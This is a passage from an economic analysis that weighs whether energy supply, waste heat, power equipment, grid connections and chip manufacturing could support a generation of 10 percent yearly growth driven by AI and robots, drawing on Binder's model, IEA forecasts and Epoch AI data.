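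In economic terms, Murphy claims that the elasticity of substitution between physical necessities and everything else is below one. That seems right for food and heating. But an essential input can still be cheap if its supply keeps up with demand, as natural resources are now. His argument therefore applies only once energy use has stopped growing. He expects that within a few centuries at most, and possibly within decades as fossil fuels decline, but the decoupling argument does not support this forecast about energy supply.

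### Fuel, sunlight and waste heat

The world used just over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). If energy use grew 7.8 percent a year, it would reach about 4,000 exajoules a year after 25 years and total about 45,000 over that period. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, count roughly 640,000 exajoules of coal, oil and gas in the ground, nine-tenths of it coal. So fuel would not run out within a generation, although burning 45,000 exajoules' worth would do enormous damage to the climate. At the same growth rate, the whole stock would be gone in just under 60 years.

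Sunlight is far more plentiful. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that 5.47 million exajoules reach Earth each year, of which the planet absorbs 70 percent. People now use energy equal to 1/6,400 of the absorbed amount, and would use about 1/970 after 25 years of such growth.

Waste heat would become a problem sooner. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Physicists calculate the resulting temperature from the Stefan-Boltzmann law, which Murphy uses in this form:

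σT^4 = absorbed sunlight + waste heat

Both terms on the right are in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, σ is a physical constant, and T is the temperature at which the planet radiates, about 255 kelvin (minus 18°C). Greenhouse gases keep the ground about 33 degrees warmer than that. Absorbed sunlight averages 240 watts per square metre, and waste heat from present energy use is about 0.04. Murphy gives 0.1 for the year 2000, but he spreads the heat over the Earth's disc, which has a quarter of the surface's area.

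Warming the planet by one degree takes about 3.8 watts per square metre, which is 100 times today's waste heat. The time this would take depends on how fast energy use grows:

| Growth in energy use | Waste heat alone warms Earth by 1°C | Energy use equals all absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | after 233 years | after 442 years |
| 7.8% a year | after 61 years | after 116 years |
| 10% a year | after 48 years | after 92 years |

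After 25 years at 7.8 percent, waste heat would have warmed the planet by about 0.07 degrees. The equation leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour. These could make the warming two or three times as large and bring the one-degree date forward by 10 to 15 years. But the figures assume that the energy comes from fuel or nuclear reactions. Solar power adds much less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway.

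Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 100 years if energy use grew by 10 percent a year, and in 67 years at 15 percent. The 15 percent comes from the recent growth of AI's electricity use, but they apply it to all the world's energy use. AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, so the 67-year figure illustrates compound growth but is a poor guide to the future. Murphy gets just over 400 years at 2.3 percent growth, and stresses that he doesn't mean it as a prediction.

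Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, put the same physics into a model of economic growth. Heat from production damages both output and technical progress, and nothing can replace the planet's capacity to shed it, so the strict formula applies. Technology improves by 1.9 percent a year, but in their standard case output per unit of heat improves by only 0.4 percent a year, and growth eventually slows to that rate. Output per person is 0.7 percent lower in 2100 than it would have been without the heat damage, and 91 percent lower in 2400.

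Their dates look much too early. In the model, waste heat warms the planet by one or two degrees by 2100, but the equation above gives less than a twentieth of a degree for the same assumed growth in energy use. They also note that a real economy facing such losses would invest heavily in ways to produce less heat. Their long-run result doesn't depend on the dates, though. An economy on Earth can't grow forever at 10 percent, or even at 2 percent, unless it keeps getting more output from each unit of heat.

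### How much room is left

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some resource must eventually stop growth, but ask whether it would do so soon enough to matter. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the first farming societies, and in their view one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared in that time. From this they estimate a roughly 40 percent chance that a new one would appear before growth sped up another tenfold.

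They then reduce that estimate after looking at particular inputs. They calculate that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth. But their figure for sunlight is about a quarter of the actual value and their figure for energy use is about double, so the possible increase is closer to 9,000-fold. They also calculate that built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and so could expand roughly 70-fold. They conclude that world output could grow about 100-fold even if nobody learned to use land or energy more efficiently, and judge it "unlikely" that limited inputs would prevent explosive growth.

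They give even less weight to ultimate physical limits, such as the minimum energy a computation needs, and call it "very unlikely" that these would prevent explosive growth this century. They estimate that physics would allow computers on Earth to run 10^17 virtual workers, more than ten million for each person alive.

Waste heat would limit energy use sooner than the supply of sunlight would, since a 100-fold increase in energy from fuel or reactors would warm the planet by a degree. But output takes 48 years to grow 100-fold at 10 percent a year, and a generation of such growth multiplies output only 11-fold. There would also be enough land. Solar panels that turned a fifth of average sunlight into electricity could supply all 4,000 exajoules from about 3.7 million square kilometres, less than 4 percent of habitable land.

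This answer addresses how far the economy could expand but not how fast. Besiroglu argues similarly in the debate with Clancy that a resource can seriously limit growth only if it is vital, has no substitute even with advanced technology, and can't be increased about tenfold by any effort. Energy meets the first two conditions but not the third, since its supply could grow far more than tenfold. But if a tenfold increase took a century, the energy supply would grow only 2.3 percent a year, even if much more sunlight were available. With GDP per unit of energy improving by 2 percent a year, the economy would then be limited to growth of about 4.4 percent a year.

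Erdil and Besiroglu consider how fast an economy can build capital. They point out that China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15 percent, and they see no strong reason why AI couldn't help an economy build twice as fast. But China, like Guyana, could rely on imports, which the world as a whole can't do.

The absolute limits on fuel, sunlight and heat would therefore not stop 10 percent growth within one generation. If energy use kept growing by 7.8 percent a year, fuel and waste heat would become serious constraints in the second or third generation. Growth could still stay below 10 percent in the first generation if energy supply expanded too slowly or new mines took too long to open.

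## Whether electricity supply could grow fast enough

If the world economy grew by 10 percent a year and GDP per unit of energy improved by 2 percent, energy use would rise by about 7.8 percent a year, and electricity output would have to grow at least that fast. Electricity provides only about a fifth of the energy that households and firms use, and most of the rest comes from burning fuel. If electricity also replaced that fuel within 25 years, its output would have to grow by 11 to 12 percent a year, even allowing for the heat that engines and boilers now waste.

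### What countries have built before

| | Growth in electricity output per year |
|---|---|
| China, 2000 to 2010 | 12% |
| China, 2010 to 2020 | 6% |
| China, 2000 to 2025 | 8.5% |
| United States, 1950 to 1973 | 8% |
| United States, since 2007 | almost none |
| World, 2025 | 3% |

Between 2000 and 2025, China's electricity generation grew fast enough to meet the lower requirement. It rose from about 1,360 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year to more than 10,000. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 100,000 American homes use in a year. For one decade, China's generation also grew fast enough to meet the higher requirement.

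China was catching up, and in 2000 it generated less than a tenth as much electricity per person as the United States. But the United States was already the richest large country in 1950, and its electricity output then grew by almost 8 percent a year for 23 years. So a frontier economy can build power stations this quickly, though most of that growth came before federal environmental reviews began in 1970. GDP grew only about half as fast as electricity output, because much of the new power went to things like refrigerators and air conditioners.

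Growth in American electricity use has been nearly zero since 2007, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. World demand grew by 3 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The world generates about 31,000 TWh a year, so growth of 7.8 percent would mean adding 2,400 TWh in the first year, more than two and a half times what it added in 2025.

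### Data centres need far less than a fast-growing economy

Most of the current debate about AI and electricity concerns data centres, which use a small part of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) updated its forecasts in April 2026 in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. The report's summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before. The IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3 percent of the world's electricity, which is an increase of about 465 TWh in five years. If the world's total electricity use grew by 7.8 percent a year, it would rise by about 14,000 TWh over the same five years, 30 times as much.

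The IEA's forecast may be too low. CSIS counts enough American projects in development to use over 800 TWh a year by 2030, almost twice the growth that the IEA expects for the whole world. The two figures differ mostly because of assumptions about how many of these projects developers will finish on time. The IEA thinks shortages of equipment and grid connections make the higher forecasts for 2030 less likely, but that growth could be faster afterwards. It also finds that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But some newer uses, such as video and AI agents, take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Small errors in estimating either trend would change the forecast a lot.

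But even at CSIS's figure, total American electricity use would grow by only about 3 percent a year. If the country could add no more than that, GDP per unit of electricity improved by 2 percent a year, and nothing could replace electricity, the economy could grow by about 5 percent a year. That would be near the top of the range that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, but only half of what double-digit growth requires.

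The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy use by 1 to 4 percent in 2035. The effect is small because the IEA expects most of the gains to come in rich countries and in office work, which uses little energy. Growth of 10 percent a year from 2026 would instead leave energy use in 2035 about 70 percent above its recent trend. The IEA's estimate comes from a task-by-task calculation of modest productivity gains, so it can't be used to predict energy use in an economy full of robots and new factories.

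The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank critical of efforts to replace fossil fuels, argues in *The Rise of AI* that if AI added $10 trillion to American output over a decade, people would spend some of their new wealth on things that use energy. It estimates that these would use the equivalent of about five billion barrels of oil, and says this is far more than AI itself would need. The comparison looks wrong for such a modest boom, since gas-fired power stations supplying CSIS's 800 TWh a year would burn that much energy in about five years. At 10 percent growth, though, the rest of the economy would need far more energy than the data centres.

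### Turbines and transformers

The companies that make power equipment would face the biggest jump at the start. Each year they have to replace worn-out equipment and supply whatever the system needs to grow:

new equipment per year = (growth rate + share that wears out) × existing equipment

If 3 percent of the electricity system's equipment wears out each year, growing the system by 3 percent a year requires new equipment equal to 6 percent of the existing stock. Growing it by 7.8 percent a year requires 10.8 percent, so yearly equipment production has to rise by 80 percent. After that, production needs to grow only as fast as the system. In a country where electricity use has been flat, the initial increase is more than threefold, from 3 percent of the stock to 10.8 percent.

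Makers of gas turbines already have more orders than they can fill. The American manufacturer GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 62 gigawatts (GW) in the autumn of 2025 (GE Vernova 2025). By July 2026 it had 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026). Siemens Energy had another 69 GW and Mitsubishi 35 GW of large turbines, Jaffe (2026) reported in August. A gigawatt of turbines running nonstop generates almost 9 TWh in a year, so these 220 GW could generate about 1,900 TWh a year. Steam turbines running on their waste heat could add as much as 50 percent. The three companies will take years to fill these orders, which would supply roughly one year of 7.8 percent growth in the world's electricity.

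Investment can shorten this queue, because turbines need factories, skilled workers and special alloys, none of which is running out. GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW in the quarter that Jaffe describes, while signing agreements for 20 GW. At that rate of shipment it would need almost ten years to clear its backlog, so to deliver by 2031, as it has promised, it would have to roughly double its output. Utility Dive reported that the company had already hired hundreds of factory workers and bought hundreds of machines by October 2025. Higher demand is also attracting competitors. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) describes expansion at all three big manufacturers and the return of an Italian one to the American market.

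But manufacturers will expand only to meet demand they trust to last. Orders had slowed by late October, according to *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026). A turbine factory needs many years of steady orders to pay for itself, so a company that expects the AI boom to fade has good reason to let customers wait.

American buyers were also waiting about two and a half years in 2025 for large transformers, which raise or lower the voltage so that power can travel long distances. Siemens Energy plans to increase its capacity to make them by 50 percent by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). That would be growth of more than 10 percent a year, which is fast for heavy industry but still short of the initial 80 percent jump. GE Vernova's $9 billion purchase of Trench, which makes high-voltage equipment,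 adds no capacity until GE Vernova enlarges the factories.

### Grid connections and power lines

A finished power station can't sell electricity until the grid operator connects it. The newsletter article *AI is breaking the grid and no one’s ready* puts the projects waiting for a connection in the United States at over 2,000 GW, more than the 1,300 GW of power stations the country already has. This overstates what developers would build, because many apply in several places and later withdraw. Projects finished in recent years typically took about five years from application to operation. Part of this delay is procedural, as engineers study how each project would affect the grid and developers then argue over who pays for upgrades.

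Better rules could connect some customers sooner without new lines. Grids have to meet demand in the few hours when it is highest, so they have spare capacity most of the time. The IEA recommends faster connections for data centres that agree to cut their use when demand peaks. This could help a lot in the next few years, but once the spare capacity is in use, supplying more power will require more lines.

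New long-distance lines are the slowest part of the American electricity system to build, mainly because of permits. The developers of SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years getting approval and two to three years on construction. The National Center for Energy Analytics expects new transmission to take five to ten years and sees no clear way to speed it up much. It thinks the country can technically meet the demand from AI, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. The center's preference for gas influences its advice on what to build, but China's record supports its view of the obstacles, because the Chinese grid has grown several times faster using much the same steel and copper.

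Money is less of a problem. American regulated utilities expect to spend $1.1 trillion through 2030 to meet growing demand, according to The Information, which is well under 1 percent of GDP a year. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, published in the IMF's magazine, still considers grid investment a central constraint on the economy. He warns that a lack of power could delay the spread of AI and keep inflation higher, with some regions overheating while the rest of the economy stays weak. Data centres' owners are rich enough that they can usually outbid other users for power. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, notes that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. But if every industry grew by 10 percent a year at once, they couldn't all outbid one another, and higher prices would help only by bringing new supply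 or saving energy.

### Solar panels and reactors

Solar farms are the quickest power plants to build. According to the newsletter, a solar farm with batteries takes 18 to 36 months, a gas plant takes longer and a nuclear plant takes a decade. China, which has the world's largest power system, installed more than 300 GW of solar panels and about 119 GW of wind turbines in 2025. In typical conditions these will generate around 600 TWh a year, or 6 percent of all the electricity China uses. One year of solar and wind construction alone therefore came fairly close to 7.8 percent growth.

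The world as a whole is further away. A gigawatt of solar panels generates about 1.4 TWh a year, so supplying the full 2,400 TWh would take around 1,700 GW of new panels a year. Factories can already make more than 1,000 GW a year, well above what builders install. Panel production has been one of the world's fastest-growing industries, so the necessary increase would not be unusual. Outside China, land permits, grid connections and storage limit solar more often than the supply of panels does.

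Solar panels also return the energy used to make them quickly enough to allow fast growth. Today's panels take about a year to do so and last about 25 years. If the stock of panels grew by 7.8 percent a year, and another 4 percent needed replacing, making new panels would use about 12 percent of the existing panels' output, leaving 88 percent for everything else.

Nuclear power could not contribute much in the first decade. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about ten years each to build, and the National Center for Energy Analytics says that the industry's supplier base has shrunk. Licensing and lack of practice both contribute to the delay. They slow China less, so it builds reactors in five or six years. Data-centre operators have signed conditional agreements for 45 GW of small reactors, up from 25 GW a year earlier, according to Development Docket's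 *IEA* (2026), a summary of the IEA's report. Most of these reactors use designs that nobody has yet built commercially.

As with mines, builders could eventually make up for reactors' long build times by starting more projects at once. With ten-year build times and demand growing by 7.8 percent a year, they would need to start about twice as many reactors each year as they would if construction were instant. But reactors started today wouldn't generate power until the mid-2030s, and until then growth would depend on sources that are faster to build.

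### An all-electric robot economy

Today's queues exist partly because people have to make the turbines and string the wires. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy, robots do this work and energy output first doubles in just over four years, compared with nine years at 7.8 percent growth. But that result assumes today's mix of energy, and Binder estimates that the remaining oil could support only about one doubling of the world's stock of machines and buildings. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do enormous damage to the climate.

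Binder therefore also runs versions in which electricity replaces all fossil fuels. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel, which raises electricity demand by 42 percent. He then calculates how much steel, electronics and construction each type of power station needs, using cost projections from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The growth rates below are continuous, assume round-the-clock factories and full reinvestment, and leave out construction delays.

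| Source of all electricity | At 2023 costs | At 2030 costs | At 2035 costs | Doubling time at 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 12 months |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 13 months |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 17 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 18 months |

With today's energy mix, an automated economy would grow at a rate of 0.79 per year, doubling its output in 11 months. If oil and gas became five times as expensive to extract, the rate would fall to 0.58. Giving up fossil fuels would thus slow the economy considerably, but it would still grow far faster than 10 percent a year.

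The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows why power matters so much. For each industry, Binder calculates the payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use as well. No economy can grow faster than one divided by the longest payback time. Machine-tool makers need about a month and steel mills less than three weeks, but solar power generation needs 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64. With that limit and the smaller ones from other industries, the all-solar economy grows at 0.48, compared with 1.15 for one that uses today's energy sources. (Both figures leave out things only people need, such as offices.)

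Four hours of batteries can't power a factory through the night, though, let alone a cloudy week. At 2030 costs, they lower the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.45. If each further four hours added the same amount of time to reproduction, 12 hours of storage would lower the rate to about 0.27, or 31 percent a year. If people also consumed half of all output, growth would fall to about 14 percent, before counting construction delays. This is a rough extrapolation, and a real grid would need less storage because it could combine solar with wind, nuclear and long-distance lines, and some factories could stop at night. Still, storage could use up most of the margin between Binder's headline growth rates and 10 percent.

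Better technology would restore that margin. Binder describes a solar power system that robots would build quickly, using thin panels that last one year instead of 25. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. With factories and normal delays also included, it could double every 16 days. He calculates this from the weight of each part and the energy needed to make its materials, so the figure doesn't depend on cost trends continuing. However, the design relies on perovskite cells, a light type of solar cell that manufacturers haven't yet produced on a large scale, and on robots that can build and replace whole solar farms every year. This suggests that physics allows much faster growth than today's solar farms do, though a generation of 10 percent growth would not need anything so extreme.

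### Generating power on site

Developers who can't wait for the grid can build their own power stations. In the United States, developers now plan to burn gas on site at many data centres, and the IEA's satellite tracking finds that land clearing or construction has begun at about a fifth of these power projects. Building on site avoids the connection queue and the need for new transmission lines, but it worsens the shortage of turbines. A grid can cover a broken turbine with power from elsewhere, while an isolated site needs its own spares. AI computing also makes demand swing by more than half within a second. The IEA calculates that a site therefore has to install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses.

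The IEA expects on-site gas to supply between 15 and 27 GW of data-centre power worldwide by 2030. Even 27 GW running continuously would generate less than 240 TWh a year. That is half of what all data centres used in 2025, but it would cover only about five weeks' growth in electricity demand if the world economy were growing by 10 percent a year.

On-site solar could expand much further, because it doesn't need turbines or pipelines. A site that used 1 GW around the clock would need about 30 square kilometres of panels, extra land for the gaps between them, and batteries for the night. On-site solar would suit new industrial areas in sunny, empty places, where robots could build factories next to the panels. Aluminium smelters and chip factories could run there without waiting for approval of a long-distance power line. Existing cities and factories would benefit much less, because they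 have little room for panels and would still depend on the grid for most of their growth.

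## Whether chip production could grow fast enough

AI needs computing power to replace any worker, including a manual worker. In Binder's model, software running on chips in data centres controls the robots, which have no computers of their own. A shortage of chips could therefore hold back the whole machine workforce, even with plenty of electricity. How soon that would happen depends mainly on how much computing power it takes to do a person's job, which is very uncertain.

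### How many chips it would take

Binder's figure of about 130 workers per eight-chip server is based on Carlsmith's estimate of one petaFLOP/s for the brain. Because chips can run day and night, replacing one full-time worker takes only 0.23 petaFLOP/s of constant computing. Binder puts the capacity of the server, which uses Nvidia H100 chips, at 30 petaFLOP/s.

That figure is about twice what the server can normally do. It matches Nvidia's peak speed for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database instead compares the world's AI chips by their speed on ordinary 8-bit operations. On that basis, the server performs about 16 petaFLOP/s and could replace about 70 workers, or almost nine per chip.

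The database counts every chip as a multiple of the H100, so a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, 4 million of them in the last quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that pace, 2026 sales would be equivalent to about 30 million H100s.

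| Computing per worker | H100s to replace 160 million American workers | Time at 2026 sales | H100s to replace 3.6 billion workers worldwide | Time at 2026 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the brain estimate | 18 million | 7 months | 410 million | 14 years |
| 10 times as much | 180 million | 6 years | 4.1 billion | 140 years |
| 1,000 times as much | 18 billion | 600 years | 410 billion | 14,000 years |

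If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would need just over two years to have enough chips to replace everybody, assuming AI needed as much computing as the estimate for the human brain. It would take just under five years if AI needed 10 times as much, and just under ten if it needed 1,000 times as much. But in the last case production would have to grow about 8,000-fold, so these times depend heavily on how long such growth can continue.

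The top row is probably too optimistic for today's AI. It implies that the chips sold by the end of 2025 could already do the work of 175 million people, more than the whole American workforce. Yet Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did only 1.4 percent of American work in mid-2026. This is partly because AI can't do most jobs yet, and because many chips are used to train new models or to choose posts and advertisements for social media. But AI companies are also short of chips, which suggests that today's software gets much less work out of a chip than the brain estimate implies.

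### Machines, factories, packaging and memory

Chip designers such as Nvidia send their plans to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and joins the finished logic chips, which do the calculating, to memory from other companies. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

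Printing the finest circuits takes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 of the standard machines a year. It planned to add 30 percent to that capacity in 2027 and was studying another 30 percent for 2028, which would raise the total to about 110 a year. By October, its chief executive was warning that this would not fully meet demand in either year, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers have asked about placing orders for 2030. An analyst quoted in Mark Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* expects TSMC to get 38 of the roughly 45 machines it would like in 2027.

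Chip output depends on all the machines in use, and ASML had sold roughly 300 of this kind by the end of 2025. Its plans would increase that number by a little under a quarter each year, so doubling it would take more than three years. ASML also sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers. These can add output sooner, but the rest of the factory still has to keep pace (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

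The factories themselves take longer to build. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026) puts the time from breaking ground to volume production at roughly three to five years, and the cost at roughly $30 billion to $80 billion per factory. A factory started now would produce little before 2030. TSMC can save some time by converting older production lines. The analyst Lapedus quotes expects the company's yearly investment to rise from just under $60 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2028.

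AI companies can also get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and laptops. The four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. But this source won't last long if AI computing keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. Suppose wafer output grows by 23 percent a year, in line with the number of EUV machines, and computing per wafer grows by 32 percent a year, in line with the long-run improvement in computing per dollar. AI's share of wafers would then have to pass half in late 2028 and reach 100 percent around 2030. After that, AI computing would grow by only about 60 percent a year unless ASML and the chip factories expanded faster.

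Packaging, the step that joins logic to memory, shows how quickly part of this industry can grow. It was the main bottleneck in late 2024. TSMC's packaging capacity was about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 two years later. The newsletter techsoda, in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, cites a forecast of 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, which would be a roughly ninefold increase in three years. The forecast also has the shortfall shrinking from 20 to 10 percent of demand during 2026. Packaging started from a small base, though, and it doesn't need EUV machines.

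The worst shortage then moved to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. Sales roughly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but Epoch AI finds in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that all three companies have effectively sold out, and it expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, and even for its EUV machines.

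Making more of this memory leaves fewer wafers for other products. The founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that it takes four times as much wafer as ordinary memory, and he expects smartphone shipments to halve as a result, according to Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution! SemiAnalysis founder* (2026). He says a new bottleneck appears whenever one is fixed, and he thinks the next will be EUV machines.

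### Whether money can overcome the limit

One commenter on Binder's first post about the industrial explosion thought that leading-edge chips might be the main obstacle to doubling the world's machines and factories, and that doubling chip output every year with current technology could be tricky. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the necessary capital to be a serious obstacle, even if computing costs far more than he assumes. If chip factories take longer to build than other factories, investors can start more of them.

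The commenter was not convinced that spending could make up for long lead times, since a very complex industry would have to expand enormously. The commenter argued that chips might not hold back the first doubling of the economy but could hold back the fourth, yet doubted that chips would prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder admitted that he hadn't looked into chips in detail and that his model could miss a bottleneck in one part of a broader industry.

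Binder is right that the world could afford to spend much more on chipmaking. Sales of all chipmaking equipment should reach about $166 billion in 2026, according to an industry forecast in the newsletter *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*. Even ten times as much would be affordable, since this is less than 0.2 percent of world output. But an input can be hard to expand even if it is a small share of costs. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70 percent a year, while equipment sales are growing by 23 percent. Part of the extra money has gone into higher prices. Epoch AI reports that renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30 percent more by May 2026 than at the start of the year.

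Some of this delay comes from caution. ASML has to hire staff and order parts long before it delivers a machine, and its customers' plans could change in the meantime. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), a summary of the company's July investor call, reports that the planned expansion needs no new clean rooms. ASML could presumably expand faster if it built some, and it might do so if customers paid in advance or governments guaranteed orders. But its suppliers would have to expand as well, and training specialists takes time even with more money.

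Build times matter much more for yearly doubling than for slower growth. If a factory takes four years to build and output has to double every year, builders must always have 15 times the industry's existing capacity under construction. For growth of 30 percent a year the multiple is 1.9, and for 10 percent it is less than half. The commenter's doubts are therefore strong for Binder's fastest scenarios but much weaker for double-digit growth.

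Suppose that after 25 years of 10 percent growth, machines do 10.8 times as much work as all the world's people do today, and that chips last five years. The yearly output of computing would have to grow by this much every year:

| Computing per worker | Growth needed in yearly chip output, measured in H100s |
|---|---|
| Same as the brain estimate | 16% |
| 10 times as much | 28% |
| 1,000 times as much | 55% |

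All three rates are far below the present 150 percent. Even the highest is slightly below the 60 percent a year that chipmakers could sustain without taking more wafers from other products, if ASML kept up its planned pace and chips kept improving as they have. Assuming both for 25 years is a big assumption. Part of the past improvement came from calculating with less precise numbers, and Epoch AI finds little room left for that. If chips stopped improving, the number of wafers would have to grow by 55 percent a year in the last case, which would be extremely hard.

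The limit is tighter in the next few years. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. The leading AI companies have been expanding their computing about fourfold a year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they can't take much more, keeping up that pace would require total spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI is already speeding up the economy dramatically. So AI would first have to become useful enough to raise growth with roughly the computing that an economy without that boost can pay for. The extra income could then fund the factories needed to make more chips.

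AI might also help expand the industry. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe one feedback loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which robots build more chip factories. They guess that the first loop alone has about a 65 percent chance of making AI progress accelerate, and the second alone about 80 percent. These odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles, and the second loop can't start until robots can build a chip factory. Better designs could help much sooner, since they get more computing from existing factories. TSMC makes the logic part of a chip only about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, so an improved design could reach customers within months of entering production.

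### Getting more work from each chip

Better software has the same effect as more chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that hardware improvements raise computing per dollar about 1.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given task about threefold a year. Together they cut the cost of running the same AI workload at least fourfold a year. If the first AI able to do some job needed 1,000 times as much computing as the brain estimate, better algorithms alone would close the gap in a little over six years. Algorithms and hardware together would cut the cost 1,000-fold in five years. A tenfold gap would take about two years at most.

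This strongly supports Binder's view that high computing needs would delay an AI boom by years rather than prevent it. Genewein and colleagues warn, however, that the savings apply to tasks AI can already do, while more advanced AI may need much more computing. They also warn that in competitive fields such as cyber-defence, cheaper AI encourages both attackers and defenders to use more of it. The estimates come mostly from language models answering test questions, so the software that controls robots may improve at a different rate.

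Operations per second can also understate progress in hardware. AI agents that work through long tasks depend heavily on memory and fast links between chips. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Demand has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts a shortage that raises the price of the best AI and pushes ordinary users towards smaller, cheaper models. Those models should soon match today's best, so the shortage would slow the spread of the newest abilities without taking away existing ones.

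### How export controls move the limit

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. It and several allies also restrict the equipment and parts needed to make them, including EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Smuggling has weakened the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing, though the true number of smuggled chips could be less than half or more than twice that estimate.

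This implies that China had about 2 million H100s' worth of chips. By the brain estimate, those chips could replace about 17 million of its more than 700 million workers, while the United States had enough chips to replace most of its workforce. But China has a larger manufacturing industry and adds power stations several times faster, so it could more easily house and power a machine workforce if it had the chips. The limit on a boom would probably be permits and power lines in the United States and the supply of chips in China.

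China can partly make up for worse chips by using more of them. It can still buy older lithography machines, and ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China. Chips made without EUV use more electricity for the same work, but China has less trouble supplying it. So far, though, Huawei, the main Chinese designer, has had only modest results. It accounted for about 6 percent of the AI chips sold worldwide in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

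The controls also affect supply elsewhere. China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory until new American rules cut off sales at the end of 2024. That December, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million units there, worth about $1.4 billion. Epoch AI finds that American chip designers used nearly all of the world's supply by the second half of 2025. In the short run, then, the rules mostly changed which country got the memory. Over a generation, they could reduce total supply if they kept China, which builds factories fastest, from building the most advanced chip factories. They could also increase it if they pushed China to develop its own EUV machines, ending the world's dependence on one supplier.

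## Whether robots, materials and building sites could be supplied fast enough

Even with enough electricity and chips, an automated economy would still need robots, metals and sites with permission to build. Robots are the furthest from ready, because no machine on sale can yet do most manual jobs. Once robots can do those jobs, metals and building sites will matter more.

### What robots can do in late 2026

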